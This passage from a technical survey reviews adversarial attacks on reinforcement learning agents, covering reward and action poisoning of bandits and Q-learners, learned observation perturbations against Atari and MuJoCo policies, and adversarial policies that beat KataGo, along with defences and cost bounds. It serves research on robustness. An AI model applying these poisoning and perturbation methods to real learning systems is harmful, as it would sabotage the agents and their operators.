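A DDPG attacker can get stuck even when it has found an attack that works. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) demonstrated this in *The problem with DDPG*, using a task with one position and one action, where a step to the left of any size earns the reward and ends the run. They trained DDPG from 10,000 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the noise, and it succeeded in 94% of cases. When they replaced the noise with a completely random action on 10% of steps, about 1% of seeds still failed after 100,000 training steps, although the replay buffer contained many rewarded steps.

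In the failed runs, the policy had drifted to the far right before DDPG could learn from a reward. The value network was flat there, because a slightly smaller step to the right earns no more than a large one, so the slope in step 5 was zero and the policy stopped changing. The value network stopped changing too, since it already gave the correct return for this policy. DDPG stayed stuck even when Matheron and colleagues switched to collecting data with the optimal policy. All runs that found the reward in the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it after 1,600 steps.

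Their analysis covers DDPG and TD3 in deterministic environments with rare rewards. An attacker can create the same problem by rewarding itself only when the victim takes the target action. Perturbations too small to change the action then all earn the same reward, so the slope is zero. For reward poisoning, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the count of off-target steps with a continuous penalty. For each state the attacker cares about, the penalty measures how far the victim's highest Q-value for an unwanted action exceeds its highest Q-value for a target action, plus a small margin. This rewards partial progress, but the policy with the lowest penalty may not be the one with the fewest off-target steps.

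Even with a smoother penalty, the attacker still has to encounter the relevant states during training. In the same paper, TD3 on its own never taught a Q-learning victim all the target actions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to random noise, which seldom led the victim to rarely visited target states. TD3 did much better when it started from a hand-designed attack that steered the victim to those states and learned only a correction to each of that attack's changes.

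Results also vary between training runs. In a driving game, Lillicrap and colleagues' five DDPG runs averaged −393 and the best scored 1,840. Some runs learned to complete a lap, while others learned nothing sensible. On a task where a robot arm hits a ball with a stick, the average was 0.30 and the best 1.74, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planning algorithm scores 1. One failed attempt to train an attacker is therefore weak evidence that the victim is safe. An attacker who practises in simulation can train several policies and keep the best, but five runs of the length used in the online-poisoning study would take 120 hours instead of 24. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much their DDPG results varied between runs.

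The measured cost of a trained attack is an upper limit on the cost of the optimal attack, apart from sampling error. Even a successful run does not show how much lower the optimal cost is, and Lillicrap and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed with nonlinear networks. The value network does not provide a lower limit, because it estimates the return of the current policy rather than the best one, and its estimates were less accurate on harder tasks.

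Comparing DDPG's policy with a strong planner does not show how far it is from the optimum either. The planner in Lillicrap and colleagues' tests had full access to the simulated physics, but it looked only 0.25 to 0.6 seconds ahead and made one round of improvements per step. DDPG scored higher than this planner on several tasks, so the planner's score was not the optimum.

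## Attacks on a deep policy that has stopped learning

When the victim's policy is fixed, the attack state doesn't need to include the victim's weights, and the attacker can practise on the same victim as often as its resources allow. But the attacker still has a large set of false observations to choose from. The Atari-playing DQN sees four frames of 84 × 84 pixels at a time, so each false observation consists of 28,224 numbers.

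### The victim as part of the environment

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained attackers for this setting with DDPG. The attacker sees the true state s and shows the victim a false state s̄ at a distance of at most ε. If the victim takes action a with probability π(a | s̄), the attacker faces a decision process in which

probability of next state s′ = sum over a of π(a | s̄) P(s′ | s, a)

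reward = − sum over a of π(a | s̄) r(s, a)

where P and r are the transition probabilities and rewards of the victim's environment. McMahan and colleagues solve a finite version of this process exactly. Here the attacker learns from the states and rewards it observes, which Russo and Proutiere call a black-box attack.

Russo and Proutiere kept changes within the budget ε by adding a final layer to DDPG's policy network. This layer shortens any change larger than ε to length ε. To test another budget, they changed this layer without retraining the rest of the network.

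They compared the result with a gradient attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which pushes each observation towards the action the victim rates lowest. The table shows how much of its average return the victim lost at ε = 0.05, when the attacker faced the policy it had trained against. DRQN is a DQN with a recurrent layer, which gives it a memory of past observations.

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | DDPG attack |
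|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| | DRQN | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| CartPole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| | DRQN | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | DDPG | 0.4% gain | 17.9% |

The attacks also worked on other policies for the same task, though not always as well. On MountainCar with discrete actions, the average loss was 28.5% across three DQN victims, compared with 49.9% for the victim used to develop the attack. Losses were smaller for DRQN than for DQN, but each task had only one DRQN victim.

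An attacker who knows the policy can learn faster by using the victim's gradients to guide exploration. In MountainCar, the victim loses 1 point per step. It scored −103 without interference and −135 under a gradient attack. A DDPG attack that explored at random, without knowledge of the policy, lowered the score to −163, and using the gradients to explore lowered it only slightly further, to −174.

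### Smooth policies

The victims with continuous actions were harder to disturb, and Russo and Proutiere connect this to smoothness. Let α be the largest change that any permitted false state can cause in the victim's action probabilities. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. No attack can then lower the victim's expected return by more than

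2α (R + γV) / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest possible size of an average reward and V the largest size of the victim's expected return without an attack. If the probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance between observations, α is at most Lε. Halving the budget then halves the bound.

The bound is loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, V can reach 100, and the bound becomes 20,000α. No attack can lower this victim's value by more than 200, so the bound is informative only if α is below 0.01.

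The bound also does not explain the experiments with DDPG victims. A DDPG victim chooses a single action in each state with certainty, and the total variation distance between two such choices is 1 even when the actions are almost identical. To cover these victims, the proof would have to assume that rewards and dynamics also change smoothly with the action, which is plausible for a car's engine force. At ε = 0.07, the DDPG attack reduced the performance of the discrete MountainCar victim by 30% and that of the continuous one by 13%, but the two victims were also trained with different algorithms.

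### Changing every pixel by a little

The first attacks on image-based agents did not learn at all. Huang and colleagues borrowed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from research on image classifiers. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. It runs the victim's network on the true image and notes the preferred action.
2. It computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of that action.
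3. It changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the probability.

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It works because thousands of tiny changes add up when they all move the output in the same direction. Suppose raising any one of the 28,224 inputs by 1 would move the gap between two Q-values by 0.01, up for some inputs and down for others. Changing every input by 0.0005 in the right direction moves the gap by 0.14. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the gap typically moves by about 0.0008.

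Later heuristics still use the gradient but with different objectives. Some, such as the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, push the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, while others make the action probabilities as different as possible from the original ones. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps within the budget instead of one. Pham and colleagues use it to attack teams of agents.

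All of these attacks treat each step separately. Even one that uses the victim's Q-values is short-sighted, because Q(s, a) is the return the victim would get if the attack stopped after the current step. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid where one cell rewards the victim, another penalises it, and every route to either goes through the same gap. An attacker that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action keeps it from going through the gap, which also protects it from the penalty. The best attack lets the victim through the gap and then steers it to the penalty.

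### Training an attacker on observations

Huan Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a network to produce the perturbations, as Russo and Proutiere had done. Instead of DDPG, Zhang's team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. (Huan Zhang is not the Zhang of the poisoning studies in earlier sections.)

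They call the result an "optimal" attack, in quotation marks, because the trained network only approximates the optimal solution of this decision process, which would be the optimal attack. They tested it on four of MuJoCo's simulated robots. The strongest earlier attack left the Ant and HalfCheetah robots nearly motionless, with small positive returns. The trained attacker made both run backwards, which gave them negative returns.

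These figures are the lowest that Zhang and colleagues obtained across several training settings. In their wider evaluation, they tested a single victim agent against hundreds of separately prepared attackers.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a victim can be vulnerable even without a neural network. They computed an exact policy for a small grid with traps and a goal, then let the attacker shift the observed position by one cell. The victim repeatedly walked into a trap. Its policy was optimal for a victim that knows its position, and such a victim has no reason to keep a safe distance from the traps.

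### Choosing a direction and leaving the pixels to a gradient

The robots' states in these tests consist of 11 to 111 numbers. With images, the cancellation described above hinders an attacker that learns its perturbations by trial and error. At the start of training, its perturbations are close to random noise, which hardly affects the victim, so the attacker can learn almost nothing from the rewards.

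A false image matters only through the action the victim takes in response. Russo and Proutiere had already used this to simplify DDPG's value network. If the victim follows a deterministic policy π, the value to the attacker of showing s̄ in state s is minus the victim's Q-value for taking action π(s̄) in s, calculated as if the attack continues. The value network can therefore take the victim's action as input instead of the false image.

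Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, built an entire attack on the same observation. Their method, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), splits the work between two parts. The "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's behaviour, and the "actor" finds the pixels that do it. A step proceeds as follows:

1. The director reads the true image and outputs a direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the direction is a list of up to 18 numbers that add up to zero, one for each action.
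2. The actor uses the victim's gradients to search for an image within the budget that shifts the action probabilities as far as possible in this direction.
3. The victim acts on that image.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its policy.

If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the director names a target action. The actor then looks for the image that makes the network rate that action furthest above the others. For a robot with continuous actions, the actor brings the victim's action as close as possible to the target.

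Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always pushes the probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. The director can therefore choose only the direction without ruling out an optimal attack. An optimal director combined with an exact actor would be an optimal attack. In practice both are approximations, so the theorem shows that the method has the right objective but does not guarantee that the attack it finds is optimal.

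The next table gives average scores of trained DQN victims in Atari games. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The heuristic column shows the lowest score among four gradient attacks. The two learned attackers trained for the same number of steps.

| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Best heuristic | Trained on observations | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
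| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

The attacker trained directly on observations did about as well as random noise in every game. PA-AD drove the victim's score lowest in all seven games, and in six tests on victims trained with another algorithm. Its lead over the best heuristic ranged from decisive in RoadRunner to negligible in Seaquest, where scores varied by more than 800 points between runs.

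Every budget in the table is smaller than one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 levels about 0.004 apart on this scale. The Pong budget is a twentieth of that gap, and rounding to whole grey levels would erase every perturbation in the table. These attackers must therefore be able to write directly to the network's numerical input. The results show how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker who can only alter a camera image or a screen would need a larger budget.

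Both learned attackers worked on the MuJoCo robots, whose observations have few dimensions. Robust Sarsa is the strongest of the earlier heuristics. It trains a Q-function whose values change little when the observation changes, then uses that function to push the victim towards bad actions.

| Robot | Numbers in the state | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Trained on observations | PA-AD |
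|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD won by the widest margin on Ant, which has the largest state. Its loss on HalfCheetah is too large to be chance over 50 runs, so its search did not reach the optimum there. Both attackers had the same budget, but PA-AD needs access to the victim's network, while the attacker trained on observations treats the victim as a black box.

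### Learning the worst behaviour first

Qiaoben and colleagues instead split the attack into two stages. In the first, the attacker ignores the victim and trains its own policy in the same environment, with the sign of every reward reversed. This "deceptive policy" is as bad at the task as the attacker can make it. In the second, the attacker uses projected gradient descent at each step to find a false observation that makes the victim's action probabilities resemble those of the deceptive policy.

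The attack needs the victim's gradients only in the second stage and trial and error only in the first, which takes little training. In Atari, the deceptive policy trained for a million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims. The stated figure for MuJoCo is 1,000 steps, but this presumably counts training updates, since a single run of these tasks can last that long. An attacker can use a trained deceptive policy against any victim of the same task.

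Qiaoben and colleagues report lower returns than the attacker trained on observations in three of four MuJoCo tasks.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Trained on observations (their rerun) | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | −493 | −841 |

The two-stage attack's lead on Ant depends on the rerun. Zhang and colleagues themselves had reached −872 with the same budget, slightly below the two-stage result, and PA-AD had reached −2,580. On Walker2d the budget was three times the one in the previous table, so the −30 is weak evidence about which method is stronger than PA-AD. On Hopper the two-stage attack left a lower return than PA-AD with a slightly smaller budget, but 50 runs are too few to be certain of the difference.

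In Atari, Qiaoben and colleagues compared their attack only with random noise and per-step heuristics, because they considered learned perturbations too inefficient there. Their attack produced the lowest or joint lowest score in all 12 combinations of game and victim. It reduced DQN's score to 0 in Space Invaders and 7 in Beam Rider, compared with 80 and 134 under the best heuristic. Each score is an average of five runs. The budgets limit the combined size of the changes rather than the change to each pixel, so the scores are not comparable with those for PA-AD.

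The method can go wrong when the attacker's budget is too small to make the victim follow the deceptive policy. That policy may aim for a disaster that takes ten wrong moves to reach, even if the attacker can force only some of them. The attacker would then do better to aim for a smaller setback that takes fewer moves. PA-AD's director can learn to do this because it is trained on what the victim actually does.

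Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack beats any weaker one if the victim's behaviour comes close enough to the deceptive policy's, but the condition is very strict. Their bound on the remaining gap in return includes the term

2γC √(β/2) / (1 − γ)²

Here β is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the two policies in any state. C is the largest average difference in return, in any state, between following the attacked victim for one step and following the deceptive policy. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, this term exceeds the largest possible gap of 200 unless β is below about 0.0002, so the evidence for the method is its measured scores.

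### Altering few steps or few pixels

A perturbation budget limits the change at each step but lets the attacker change every step. Some attackers care more about how often they interfere. Qiaoben and colleagues describe several "strategically timed" attacks, which use a rule to choose which observations to change. A natural rule is to wait until the victim strongly prefers one action, because a mistake is then likely to be harmful. Russo and Proutiere use the same signal, the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities, to decide when their attacker should follow the victim's gradients during training.

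Leaving some steps alone does not always weaken an attack, as the example of the gap in the grid shows. But the timed attacks in this group still push the victim away from its best action without choosing which action it should take instead. Qiaoben and colleagues construct another small environment in which no attack of this kind is optimal.

An attacker limited to a fixed number of altered steps per run, say 20, can use the same decision process by adding the number of remaining alterations to the attack state and "change nothing" to its options. Against a fixed policy, this multiplies the number of attack states by at most 21. The attacker can then learn both when and how to interfere.

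Russo and Proutiere's attack on Pong altered very few pixels. They summarised the image as four numbers, two for the position of the ball and one for each bat. At each step the attacker could change one of these numbers by a single pixel, for example by drawing a bat one pixel higher. This left so few options that ordinary DQN was enough to train the attacker. After 500 games of training, the attack lowered the victim's score from perfect to nearly −20, where the worst possible score is −21.

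PA-AD also cut a Pong victim's score from 21 to −21. It could alter every pixel, each by a twentieth of a grey level, whereas the attacker that moved objects changed a handful of pixels by large amounts. The object-moving attack would survive conversion to an 8-bit image, but it depends on someone who knows the game well enough to pick the four numbers, and a street scene may have no such short description.

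*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by Lan and colleagues on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Adding two well-chosen moves to the board made KataGo play badly when it searched little, although, according to a deeper search, the moves barely changed its chance of winning. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can place stones at will has easier ways to win, whereas their own attackers can only play the game normally.

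### Attackers who can only play against the victim

An opponent in a game can influence the victim only through legal moves and cannot falsify what the victim sees. The attack therefore has no perturbation budget and is measured by the computing time needed to find a winning strategy.

Gleave and colleagues defeated simulated humanoid robots in this way. The robots were not especially skilled, and an opponent could often win by causing small changes in their movements. This left open whether a much stronger victim would resist. KataGo plays far better than any human, and the rules of Go leave little room for tricks.

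KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Each "visit" extends this search by one position, so more visits mean more thorough play. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker grey-box access: it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It trained in the same way as KataGo, with three changes:

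- It played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A more exact version simulated KataGo's whole search for every reply, but this multiplied the computing cost by the number of visits KataGo used.
- It began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it won often enough. An untrained attacker would lose almost every game against the full program and have little to learn from.

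The first attacker used a trick that depended on the scoring rules: it led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. KataGo lost 99.9% of games when playing without search, though it is still about as strong as a top-100 European player in that setting. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

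A new attacker, trained against the patched program, gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best human players.

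More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. With ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, while the attacker used only 600 visits. However, the attacker loses to human amateurs because it has learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo and little else about Go.

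Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's blind spot. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer assistance. Attackers need no computing time to reuse a strategy that is simple enough for a person to learn.

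### Defended versions of KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. It won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

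In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences, starting with KataGo's continued training on such positions. A retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added that attacker's games to the training data, but another ring attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

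For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training the victim to beat it. The final victim beat all the attackers it had faced in training, but not later ones. The table compares these results with the earlier ones for which the attacker's compute is known.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
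|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Early pass | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| The same, barred from early passing | Ring capture | 4,096 | 95.7% | 14% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ring capture, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same | Ring capture, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |

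The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more. So is the separately trained ring attacker in the last row, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even after 1,401 GPU-days of training. Nine rounds of defence therefore made the victim much harder to beat at high search settings, where the original ring attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program.

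The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that this local processing might be why the program misjudges large rings. At 65,536 visits, the new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause and suspect training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses.

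The compute shares can be misleading. The transformer victim took 563 GPU-days to train, but its attacker started from the original ring attacker, which had already used 2,223 GPU-days. Building that attack from nothing might have taken more computing than training the victim. The share also looks small for the nine-round victim, partly because the victim's total includes KataGo's original training, which had nothing to do with defence. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the victim against them.

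## What it provably costs to poison simple learners

Most proofs about the cost of poisoning a victim that is still learning cover learners that keep one estimate for each option, or for each pair of state and action. Deep agents are too complicated for these proofs.

### Bandits

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm a bandit algorithm picks and the reward it earns, and can change that reward by any amount before the algorithm receives it. The attack cost is the total size of these changes. The paper proves that the attacker can make two common algorithms pick a target arm in all but a vanishing share of T rounds, at a cost that grows only as log T.

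An attacker can steer a good bandit algorithm to a target arm with little total change to the rewards, because the algorithm rarely picks arms that look inferior. A bandit's regret is the total reward it gives up by not always picking the best arm. Good algorithms keep regret over T rounds to the order of log T, so they pick each inferior arm only about log T times. Suppose the attacker knows the average rewards and lowers the reward of every better arm to just below the target arm's average. The target arm now looks best, so the bandit picks each other arm only about log T times, and the attacker changes rewards only in those rounds. If the attacker instead raised the target arm's reward to make it look best, it would have to do so in almost every round. With a gap of 0.1 between the target arm and the best arm, those changes would add up to about a million over ten million rounds.

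An attacker who does not know the averages can estimate them during the attack. Each time the bandit picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. One of the two algorithms, ε-greedy, picks a random arm with a probability that falls over time and otherwise the arm with the highest average. If that probability falls as 1/t, the attack cost is of the order

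(sum of the gaps gᵢ) × log T + σK √(log T)

where gᵢ is the amount by which arm i beats the target on average, K is the number of arms and σ is the size of the noise. In a simulation with two arms, the bandit picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. The bandit's opening picks and random exploration account for the few rounds the attacker lost.

The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the arm with the highest sum of its average and a bonus of 3σ√(log t / N), where N is the number of times it has picked that arm. If the attacker pushes an arm's average below the target's by a further amount g₀, the bandit picks that arm at most 2 + 9σ² log T / g₀² times. An attacker who knows T in advance can set g₀ to σ√(log T). The bandit then picks each other arm at most 11 times, however long the run, and the cost falls to the order of Kσ√(log T).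 *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also presents an attack on UCB whose cost grows as √(log T), and proves the first lower bound on the total cost of attacking a bandit.

Jun and colleagues place no limit on the size of a single change. Against UCB, their attacker makes a large change near the beginning and needs few afterwards, so the changes are small in total, but the attack may be easy to notice.

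### How large the false rewards must be

In their 2020 paper on Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues limit each change to a perturbation budget Δ and count only the steps on which the victim's Q-table does not match the target policy in at least one state the attacker cares about.

They first prove that a small budget cannot move the Q-values far. Imagine two copies of the victim that follow the same path, one always receiving r + Δ and the other r − Δ. In the Q-learning update, a higher reward or a higher later Q-value can never lower the result, so the real victim's Q-values stay between those of the copies. The copies converge to the true Q-values plus or minus Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). To reverse a preference, the attacker can at best lower the better action by this amount and raise the worse one by the same amount. It therefore fails if

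Δ < ½ (1 − γ) × (gap between the two true Q-values)

On the five-state chain described earlier, γ is 0.9. The best returns from the four positions before the goal are 0.9, 0.71, 0.539 and 0.385, starting with the position nearest the goal. From the leftmost position, going right returns 0.385, while walking into the wall once and then going right returns −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.385, or 0.247. The gap is 0.139, which gives a threshold of 0.0069. If the attacker's budget is below that, the victim eventually learns the correct policy whatever the attacker does.

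A second theorem guarantees success above a higher threshold. The attacker designs a new Q-table by raising the Q-values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowering the others by the same amount. It works out which rewards would produce this table and feeds them to the victim. None of these rewards differs from the true one by more than Δ. The target policy becomes optimal if

Δ > ½ (1 + γ) × gap

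or 0.132 on the chain. This is 19 times the lower threshold, and with γ = 0.99 the ratio would be 199.

A direct calculation narrows the range for the chain. If the attacker always makes the same change for a given state and action, its best option is to raise the reward for walking into the wall by Δ and lower the rewards on the way to the goal by Δ. Staying at the wall forever is then worth −1 + 10Δ, and leaving is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ, so the attack works once Δ exceeds about 0.103. Zhang and colleagues found that every attack they tested with a budget of 0.1 cost far less than the 100,000 steps of a run, and they conclude that their thresholds are not tight. But a finite run cannot show that the cost of an endless one is finite. They also kept the victim's learning rate at 0.9, while both theorems require it to shrink over time.

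### Waiting for the victim or leading it

The attack behind the threshold of 0.132 is non-adaptive, meaning that the false reward depends on the current state and action but not on what the victim has learned. The attacker has to wait until the victim happens to visit the states that matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most on the order of L⁵, where L is the covering time, the number of steps the victim needs to try every action in every state.

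Covering time can grow exponentially with the number of states. On the chain, a victim that prefers "right" goes left only when it explores, with a probability of 0.05 per step. From the starting position, it takes an average of 20 steps to move one position left, another 400 to move a second and another 7,620 to reach the wall, for a total of 8,040. Each extra position multiplies the expected time by about 19.

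Zhang and colleagues write that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but their theorem gives only an exponential upper bound and does not rule out a faster non-adaptive attack.

Their adaptive attack reads the victim's Q-table and leads the victim where it is needed:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, with the farthest first.
2. It picks the first one where the victim does not yet prefer the target action.
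3. It plans a route there that leaves the target actions it has already taught unchanged.
4. After each move, it adjusts the reward so that the victim's Q-value for that move ends up just above the alternatives if the move follows the plan, and just below them if not.

The attacker starts with the farthest state so that routes to nearer states don't have to pass through ones it has already dealt with. On the chain, this order gives the plan described earlier, which starts at the wall.

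With k target states, the expected cost is at most

k |S| |A| H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) × (|A| / ε)ᵏ × D

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode and ε is the probability that the victim explores. D is the longest average travel time between any two states, when the victim takes the best route apart from its exploration.

The factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ arises because the route to the next target state may pass through earlier ones. Where the victim has already learned the target action, it usually takes that action, even if the route needs a different one. The attacker then has to wait for the victim to take the right action by chance. With two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, this happens once in 20 attempts on average. The proof allows for such a wait at each of the k target states, so the factor is 20ᵏ, which is 8,000 for three targets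 and about 10 trillion for ten. The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number and D is itself polynomial, as it is in grid worlds.

The adaptive attack also needs a larger budget. The bound assumes that the attacker can always make the full adjustment in step 4, and the required change is inversely proportional to the victim's learning rate. In simulations on the chain, Zhang and colleagues found that this takes a budget of 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal.

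### Measured costs

The table gives the average cost on the five-state chain in runs of 100,000 steps.

| Attack | Budget | Steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, designed by hand | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, designed by hand | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, refined by TD3 | 1 | 13 |

The non-adaptive attack's cost is close to the 8,040 steps that a victim going right needs to reach the wall by chance, while the bound L⁵ would be more than 10¹⁹. The bound for the adaptive attack is also very loose. All four positions are targets, so 20ᵏ is 160,000 and the whole bound is over a million, but the measured cost is about 30.

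The comparison overstates the benefit of reading the Q-table, because the adaptive attacks had five times the budget. With a budget of 0.1, they were no better than non-adaptive ones. Adapting to the victim does help a great deal when the budget is large. When Zhang and colleagues gave every attack a budget of 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states, the cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

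The victim's learning rate of 0.9 also helps the attacker, because a single false reward almost overwrites the old Q-value. At a rate of 0.1, the same reward would move it only a ninth as far.

TD3 needed the hand-designed attack as a starting point. In tests on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a 10 × 10 grid with two target policies, the hand-designed attack always taught the victim all the target actions. For one grid policy, TD3's corrections cut the steps needed from about 1,000 to about 500. The target states formed a path, and the hand-designed attack began in the middle of it because that state was farthest from the start. For the other grid policy, the farthest state was at the beginning of the path, so each target action led the victim to the next target and TD3 had little to improve.

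The non-adaptive attack also changes rewards when the victim behaves as desired, which the count of steps off target leaves out. With a budget of 0.2, it adds about 0.105 to the reward every time the victim steps from its starting position to the goal. The victim does this on most steps, so the changes add up to roughly 10,000 over a run and continue for as long as the victim learns. To avoid these changes, the attacker would have to make leaving the wall look worse than staying there forever, which has a value of −1. This takes a change of about 1.385 to a single reward, more than ten times the 0.103 calculated above.

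### Changing the victim's actions

Some attackers intercept the victim's actions instead of its rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) proves that an attacker can control UCB by changing only on the order of log T actions over T rounds, even without knowing the arms' average rewards.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) extends the idea to victims with finitely many states and actions and episodes of H steps. It defines the attack cost as the number of actions changed, and separately counts the steps on which the victim departs from the target policy. The attacker leaves target actions alone and replaces any other action with the one that would give the lowest return if the victim followed the target policy from then on.

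To the victim, every alternative now seems worse than the target action by at least some gap g. Each step off target therefore adds at least g to its regret. If the victim's expected regret over T steps is at most R(T), then on average

actions changed ≤ steps off target ≤ R(T) / g

As with bandits, a victim that learns more efficiently is cheaper to control.

The argument requires that the target policy never chooses a state's worst action. If it did, the attacker would have nothing worse to substitute there. The attacker could still swap the target action with the best one, so that the victim learns the target policy while the environment receives the best actions. But the attacker would have to change an action on almost every step, and the victim would earn as much reward as before.

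A black-box attacker also has to discover which actions are worst. When the victim departs from the target policy, Liu and Lai's attacker tries a seemingly bad action with probability 1/H and otherwise substitutes the target action. This keeps most of each episode on the target policy, so the attacker can estimate the returns reliably. The search adds the following term to the bound:

307 |S| |A| H⁴ log(2 |S| |A| T / p) / g²

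where the guarantee holds with probability 1 − 4p. Liu and Lai tested the attack with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode over a total of 10 billion steps. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so g was at most 0.6. Even with p = 0.1, this term is then at least 12 billion, more than the number of steps in the run. The measured costs were much better than the bound and grew as log T against three different learners.

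### Changing the environment

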